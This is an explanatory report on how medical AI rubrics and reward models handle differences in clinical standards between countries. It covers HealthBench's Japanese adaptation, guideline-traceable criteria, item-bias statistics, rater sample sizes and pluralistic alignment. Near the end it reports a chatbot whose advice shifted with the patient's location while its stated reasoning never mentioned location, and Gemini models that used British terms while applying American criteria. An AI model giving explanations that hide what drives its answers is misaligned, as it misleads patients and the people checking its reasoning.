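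The full version of the dataset keeps an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, including conflicting ones. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the AI should leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it under one criterion, but include the Islamic context under another. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. For the Senegal question, these cover the effect on gender equality but don't mention Islam. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

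The full version doesn't protect a minority as well as its length suggests. To score an answer, the researchers add up the contributions of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes

$$\bar{s} \times n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is its average rating and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rate a criterion and half give it +8 and half −8, the average is zero. The criterion then has no influence, just like one that nobody cares about. Meanwhile, a criterion that one person wrote and rated +8 counts as much as one that 16 people rated +4 on average.

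To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people rank answers to prompts from a set of 140. Each prompt had three answers, the original crowd's favourite and two rewrites of it. Of these people, 297 were new to the project and came from 31 countries. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one crowd ranking per prompt, the scores matched its order for about 75% of pairs of answers.

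The crowd is easier to predict because combining the rankings hides the dissenters. Suppose people split 72–28 on every pair, and the scores favour the crowd's choice on 75% of pairs. The scores then match this share of individual choices:

$$0.75 \times 0.72 + 0.25 \times 0.28 = 0.61$$

The crowd ranking came from each answer's average position, which gives the same order as a Borda count. Even a perfect prediction of that ranking would match only 72% of individual choices. So the two results are compatible, and the higher one doesn't mean that the criteria satisfied three-quarters of the participants.

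The full and core versions did almost equally well (0.75 and 0.76) and put about 90% of pairs in the same order. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that the core keeps most of the signal. That holds for agreement with the crowd's ranking, but this measure can easily miss the loss of criteria that only a minority wanted. The post reports no results by country that would reveal such a loss.

The 75% figure also depends on which answers were scored. On the four original answers, scores from the full version matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs, and scores from the core on 58%, even though the same participants had supplied the criteria. In the later test, the researchers had rewritten one of the three answers to meet more of the criteria, which may have made the crowd's preference easier to predict.

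### Moving HealthBench to Japan

In November 2026, Hisada and colleagues published a version of HealthBench for Japan. For each of its 79 conversations, GPT-5.5 proposed changes with sources, a Japanese specialist accepted or rewrote them, and two other physicians reviewed the result.

The final version has 1,022 criteria. The team had two AI models each label the reason for every change twice. Both times, both models labeled 335 criteria (33%) as changed to fit Japanese health care. Counting criteria that got this label at least once raises the share to about 44%. Another 231 criteria had changed only in wording, and 240 hadn't changed. These shares don't describe HealthBench as a whole, because the team chose conversations partly by how much adaptation they seemed to need.

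Many of the changes concerned emergency numbers, insurance, screening programmes or drugs. An American physician would accept most of these once she knew the patient was in Japan. Other changes concerned practice norms, such as replacing American blood pressure stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension.

A case of chest pain shows what can happen without such changes. The original user wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, and one criterion gave 9 points for telling them to call a Brazilian emergency number. The team translated the conversation into Japanese and collected three answers from each of 18 models. None of the 54 answers met the translated criterion. When the physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 answers met it. The overall score of one unchanged answer from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

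The models' average scores rose only slightly, from 0.424 with the translated rubric to 0.451 with the Japanese one, and their ranking stayed much the same. But on the 44 conversations whose text was identical in both versions, 17.7% of verdicts on modified criteria changed when the judge marked the same answers again. The rate was 25.5% for criteria adapted to Japan and 7.3% for unchanged criteria, where only the judge's inconsistency could be responsible.

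As in the example of North and South, differences on individual items partly cancelled out in the average. (Some flips came from repairing faulty criteria, not from adapting them to Japan.) The translated rubric would probably be adequate for finding out which model is best, but it wouldn't be safe for training a model. Each reward depends on the criteria for one prompt, and training on the translated rubric would have taught the model to give Japanese patients a Brazilian phone number.

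Physicians from the same country sometimes disagreed even when they applied written criteria adapted to that country. When two Japanese physicians independently checked the same answer against the adapted criteria, they gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time, with a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.51.

### Should official guidelines decide?

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench's dependence on expert opinion "risks codifying regional biases". They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline. Criteria would get more weight if their evidence is rated more certain under GRADE, a widely used system for grading medical evidence. The developer could override a guideline where local circumstances require it.

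But a criterion can follow one country's guideline and contradict another's, as "recommends starting a drug now" does for the woman in Leeds, so the developer still has to choose a guideline. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this easier by attaching to each criterion a record of the issuing body, version, patient group and region, where these apply. With such records, the developer could delete the American criterion from the blood pressure rubric whenever the patient is British. Under the British weighting, Z would then score 1 and X would score 0.53. The developer would need no ratings from British physicians on that prompt, which helps when a panel has only a few people from each country.

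A collection of guidelines without region labels has the same problem as a pool of raters. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations, of which 22.3% came from Canada, 21.7% from the United Kingdom and 19.2% from Germany. A reward that counted every recommendation equally would favour countries whose medical bodies publish many guidelines online. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that regions have their own guidelines, but it organises its medical standards by quality, scenario and discipline, with no category for region.

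The word "guideline" can also be used loosely. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) describes a system that checks answers against guidelines the researchers extracted from HealthBench's rubrics, so its formal rules are based on the opinions of HealthBench's physicians.

The two specialists in Madrid follow different European guidelines in the same hospital, so region labels don't resolve every conflict. Weighting by evidence won't always help either, because the American and European committees could both draw on the SPRINT trial, and rating that trial's quality wouldn't show which committee's threshold is better.

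### Keeping guidelines current

A guideline-based rubric can go out of date quickly. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Google researchers built test cases from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. They compared its American editions from December 2025 and September 2026, and changes to 140 of the study's 354 American topics (about 40%) gave them 630 test cases. A reward based on the December text could penalise an answer that was correct by September. Version records would at least show the developer which criteria to recheck.

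The researchers also used 82 topics on which the American and international editions differ, and wrote 731 cases with a separate answer key for each edition. This is a useful way to find contested items, but the international edition generally combines American guidelines with British, European, Australasian and other ones. It therefore can't represent the norm of any single country, and a reward model meant to reflect British standards needs British guidelines instead.

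What guidelines recommend also differs from what physicians do. When nine primary care physicians worked through 200 of the cases without AI help, an AI judge found that only 50.5% of their plans followed the guidelines. Some of the cases belonged to other specialties, and the physicians often left things out. But doctors also depart from guidelines for good reasons, such as a patient's other illnesses or wishes. A reward that treats every departure as an error would teach the AI to ignore those reasons.

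### When there is no guideline

Where evidence is scarce or conflicting, BMJ Best Practice relies on expert opinion. The evidence-traceable benchmark uses professional consensus statements or, failing those, textbooks and individual institutions' standard procedures. The reward then depends on a few experts' norms, much as it would with an ordinary rubric, though the developer can at least record whose norms they are.

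On such questions, a developer could award points for saying that experts disagree and none for choosing a particular treatment. If the answer has to recommend something, physicians from the patient's country could write the criterion, and the developer could label it as local opinion. It also makes sense not to reward one particular choice where a guideline permits several. NICE allows three options for the 18-month-old with two infected ears, so a criterion that requires one specific option would be stricter than the guideline.

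Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train medical AI on more data about how real patients fared after treatment. They argue that guidelines are coarse summaries that can hide uncertainty and differences between patients, and that AI should eventually help write guidelines. Outcome data could show more precisely which children benefit from amoxicillin and how many get diarrhoea from it, but not how to weigh the benefit against the diarrhoea.

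## How can a developer find the differences that matter and decide which to keep?

Most rating datasets can't show whether physicians from different countries apply different standards, because they have too few raters per item and don't record where the raters work. To find out, a developer has to collect some ratings for that purpose and then test what the reward model learned from them. The results will identify the differences, but the developer still has to decide which ones the AI should reproduce.

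### Known raters and shared items

The developer starts by giving each rater a permanent ID and recording where she trained, where she practises, what kind of hospital or clinic she works in and which guidelines she follows. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show that an analyst without IDs would be too confident in her results. They simulated comparisons of two AI models using 5,000 safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) was 0.019 when they treated the raters of each item as new people, but rose to 0.045 when they took into account that the same people had rated many items.

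Raters from every country then judge the same items. If Danish physicians judge only Danish prompts, the developer can't separate the effect of their standards on the ratings from the effect of the prompts.

An item's wording is a poor guide to whether physicians will disagree about it. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disputes in HealthBench from features such as length and phrasing, and scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5. A model that used the full text did no better than guessing. Comparing national guidelines is a more promising way to find contested items. Prompts should also include the patient's relevant details, since missing context causes many disputes unrelated to norms.

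The developer needs to take care with the patient's country, because a British physician who reads about a patient in Chicago may judge by what she thinks American doctors do. The developer could first ask raters to imagine the patient in their own clinic, and later repeat some items with a named country. If naming the country ends the disagreement, the raters accept that the answer depends on the place. If the disagreement persists, it is about the medicine or about values.

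Asking raters for reasons helps identify mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label in a language task and then, in a second round, judge whether each label-explanation pair was valid. A physician who overlooked the return visit in an answer would probably notice this in the second round, but one who rejected the answer because her national guideline calls for immediate treatment would not change her mind.

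### Separating norms from leniency

Educational testing has a standard method for comparing groups item by item. An item shows differential item functioning if people from two groups respond to it differently even when they are alike in whatever the test measures. Applied to raters, the simplest version of the model is

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i + d_j + \delta_{jc}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $i$ approves item $j$, $\theta_i$ is her general leniency, $d_j$ is how easily the item wins approval, and $\delta_{jc}$ is the extra shift for raters from country $c$. A shift of 0.8 raises approval from 40% to about 60%. A practice norm would appear in $\delta_{jc}$.

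The ratings alone can't determine the size of these shifts, because adding 0.8 to the leniency of everyone in a country and subtracting 0.8 from all that country's shifts leaves every prediction unchanged. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five items whose true shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth item has no shift will estimate −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and so conclude that the first three items differ most between the groups.

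The shared set therefore needs anchors, which are items that physicians everywhere should judge alike, such as whether to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain. If no anchors are known, the analyst can set the median shift to zero, which recovers the right values in this example because most of the items are uncontested. This method could fail if guidelines conflict on most of the items, so a set with 20 contested items should have more than 20 uncontested ones.

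With many countries, there may be no item that works the same way in all of them. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), a paper on international school tests, lets the baseline countries vary from item to item instead of choosing one reference country. It assumes that only a few combinations of item and country are unusual.

A large shift is a reason to look at the item, but it doesn't by itself prove that a norm caused the shift. The translation may be poor, or a drug name may be unfamiliar in one country.

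### How many raters are enough?

To compare approval rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ on one item, the usual approximation for the number of raters needed per country is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the countries agree, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (80% power). Detecting a difference of 60% against 40% takes about 95 raters per country, and 80% against 40% takes about 20. The approximation is unreliable for a difference as sharp as North and South's, 90% against 10%, but an exact calculation gives seven.

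A developer would need 5,700 physicians to have 95 from each of HealthBench's 60 countries. A developer with fewer physicians could group them by the guideline they follow.

These figures are for a single item chosen in advance. Among 40 items on which two countries agree, a 5% threshold will flag about two by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests corrects for this, but for a set of 20 items it would raise the number of raters needed from 95 to about 180. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), which compares American and South African students on 30 physics questions, uses the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. It also classifies each difference by size, with 60% against 40% counted as moderate and 80% against 40% as high.

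Grouping similar items reduces the number of raters needed. The developer could write ten cases like the woman with a reading of 134/84, varying her age and risk, and compare how often each country's raters choose the drug across all ten. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one rater's answers to two such cases, using $m$ cases instead of one multiplies the number of raters needed by $\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)/m$. The table applies this to a 60–40 difference.

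| Correlation between a rater's answers | 1 case | 5 cases | 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 27 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 42 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 65 | 61 |

Having each physician answer ten cases saves the least when individual physicians are most consistent. A physician who always follows her guideline will answer all ten the same way, so the last nine add little information about her country. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) likewise argues that, once an analysis of human ratings of text accounts for individual raters, its statistical power depends on the number of raters as well as the number of judgements.

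The guidelines also have to differ in the same direction across the cases in a group. If the American guideline recommends more treatment in five cases and less in the other five, the differences will cancel out unless the developer codes each choice by the guideline it follows.

### Testing the reward model

Once the developer knows where the countries differ, they can use the shared items to test the reward model against raters whose choices it wasn't trained on.

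The simplest check is to calculate the model's accuracy by country, separately for contested and routine items. In the blood pressure example with 600 raters, a pooled model that ranks the drug first matches the preference of 62.5% of the panel but only 10% of the British raters.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) made a similar comparison for public opinion. It converted the scores of seven open reward models into predicted shares for each answer to a survey question, and compared these with the answers of American demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, so replacing one reward model with another may not remove a bias. The overall match is harder to interpret, because doubling a model's scores makes its predicted shares more extreme without changing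 how it ranks the answers.

The developer should also compare each pair's score gap with the log-odds of its vote share, always subtracting the scores in the same order, such as drug minus no drug. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel out, which they couldn't in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The vote shares are also uncertain. For an even split, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 raters and 5 with 95.

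To see how much influence a country has, the developer can retrain the model without that country's raters. For the blood pressure example, a model that fits the remaining votes perfectly would have these gaps:

| Country left out | Raters who prefer the drug | Score gap, drug minus three-month trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| United States | 17.5% | −1.55 |
| Germany | 70% | 0.85 |
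| United Kingdom | 73% | 0.99 |

Only removing the Americans reverses the ranking. Real models also change when they are trained on less data or from a different random starting point, so the developer should compare each model with others trained after removing the same number of raters at random.

The last test changes only the patient's location. The developer scores the same two answers for a woman in Leeds and a woman in Chicago, and checks whether the gap between the scores moves towards each country's vote share. Wong changed the location in prompts to a chatbot and found that it never mentioned location in its reasoning, even though location changed its advice. The developer therefore needs to change the prompt rather than rely on the model's explanations. Since the result from one prompt may be unusual, the test needs many cases, including some where location shouldn't matter. Adding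 an irrelevant sentence instead of the location would show how much the scores move in response to details that shouldn't affect them.

A model can also adapt only its vocabulary to a location. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* found that Gemini models sometimes referred to the NHS and the British emergency number while applying criteria closer to American ones. On matched cases, they followed American guidance 11.1 percentage points more often than international guidance. Both answers in the location test should therefore use the same local terms and differ only in treatment.

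### Three views on what to keep

Evidence-based medicine holds that patients with the same condition and the same wishes should get the care that the best evidence supports. On this view, much of the variation between countries is unwarranted, and a developer who preserves it preserves mistakes. But a neutral reference is hard to find. Bui and colleagues point to two benchmarks that translated a Spanish medical exam into other languages and treated the Spanish physicians' answers as correct everywhere, without consulting physicians elsewhere. They also note that American and German-speaking experts use different tools to decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis. Both groups have access to the same research, but the American guideline combines bone density with a calculator of about ten variables, while the German-speaking countries' tool adds about 50 variables to bone density, sex and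 age.

Perspectivism, a movement in research on data labelling, treats disagreement as information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which includes several perspectives only when people label the data, from a strong version, which also includes them in the model's output. Jafari and colleagues take this side for psychiatry, arguing that averaging three coherent clinical approaches produces an arithmetic compromise that erases all three. The weak version is easy to accept, because keeping individual ratings takes little effort and a developer can always combine them later. The strong version needs some way to exclude errors before they reach a patient, because a rater can be coherent and still be wrong.

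A third view is that answers should follow the law and professional standards of the place where the patient is. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) argues that a Japanese version of HealthBench should follow Japanese guidelines, regulations and cultural norms. For example, one of the original criteria concerns unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid that requires a prescription in Japan. Bui and colleagues describe a study of a health chatbot in India in which locally suitable breastfeeding advice lost marks under HealthBench's rubrics for omitting an American federal law. However, a local standard may be out of date, or may reflect a shortage that doesn't affect the patient.

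Evidence about patient outcomes could help developers choose between these views, but Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether people fare better with uniform or adapted answers. Professional training seems to influence which approach people prefer. At least three-quarters of the anthropologists they surveyed in each country preferred adapting answers to culture, while the medical professionals were divided.

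### Several answers, a local answer or a random one

A developer who keeps a difference still has to decide how the AI should express it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three options.

An AI with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. If a parent asks about a child's earache, the AI explains both watchful waiting and immediate antibiotics. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if the limits are too wide, the AI presents a discredited treatment as equal to a sound one.

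With steerable pluralism, the AI follows a perspective that the user or developer specifies, such as British practice. This suits a patient who needs one clear recommendation. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can stereotype people, and that a developer must decide which perspectives to allow.

Distributional pluralism requires the AI to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this mainly for simulating a population, for example to test a survey. In medicine it has the same drawbacks as training a policy to match the raters' split.

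Presenting several views well is hard. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on health questions that involve conflicting values, such as whether to refuse a vaccination. The highest score for covering the relevant values was about 41%, from a small model given only an instruction to be pluralistic. A system that combined several specialised models usually did worse. These models are now old. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several views directly.

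### Four contested items

The table shows what each view implies for four cases in which raters from different countries might disagree.

| Case | Evidence-based medicine | Perspectivism | Local law and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily aspirin for a healthy 70-year-old | Correct the ratings | Correct them if the reasons are invalid | Follow the current national guideline |
| Metamizole for a patient in Chicago | Recommend an effective drug she can get | Keep the ratings and the reasons | Recommend an approved drug |
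| Driving after a seizure | Explain the risk | Treat a misstated rule as an error | Give the local rule |
| Withdrawing a ventilator | Explain the prognosis and ask what the patient would want | Keep the range of views | Stay within the law |

Many doctors used to recommend daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. In 2018 the ASPREE trial reported that aspirin didn't significantly reduce cardiovascular disease in healthy older people and caused more serious bleeding. If a country has changed its guideline but some of its physicians still follow the old one, all three views support correcting their ratings. The views conflict if the national guideline still recommends aspirin. In that case the developer should follow the evidence, because deferring to the guideline would mean giving patients a drug likely to do them more harm than good.

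Correcting the ratings may not be enough, because the starting model may have learned the old guidance. In the Google study, Gemini models followed newly revised guidance in 70.9% of cases on average, and 15 percentage points more often when given the revised text.

The views lead to nearly the same answer on metamizole, the painkiller that American regulators withdrew. A patient in Chicago with a kidney stone needs a drug she can buy, whatever German physicians think of metamizole. The developer should therefore make the model's answer depend on the patient's location and use the German ratings only for patients in Germany. But swapping drug names isn't always safe. Hisada and colleagues found that replacing the name of a cough syrup with a Japanese product would have penalised a true statement, because the ingredients differ.

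British law usually requires a person with epilepsy to go a year without seizures before driving again, while some American states require three months. A compromise of seven months would be wrong in both places, and listing every country's rule would only confuse the patient. A doctor in a three-month state can still advise a patient to wait longer, because the law sets a minimum. A more serious conflict arises when a law forbids a treatment that works. Someone who defers to the law might want the AI to leave that treatment out, while a supporter of evidence-based medicine would want the patient to know that it exists. The AI can tell the patient both that the treatment works and that she can't legally get it where she lives.

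Decisions about using a ventilator leave the most room for legitimate disagreement. Evidence can show how likely a patient is to recover, but not whether she would accept living with severe disability. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) assumes that different values can lead to different but equally defensible clinical decisions. It also cites evidence that physicians' decisions don't always match the values they say they hold, so a developer should collect physicians' judgements on actual cases as well as their stated principles.

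The law still limits the options. Israel's Dying Patient Act, for example, generally lets doctors withhold a ventilator from a dying patient but not withdraw one. Within such limits, the AI should explain the reasonable choices and help the family work out what the patient would have wanted. It should not steer them toward what is usual in their country, because the patient may not share the values of most physicians, or most people, where she lives.
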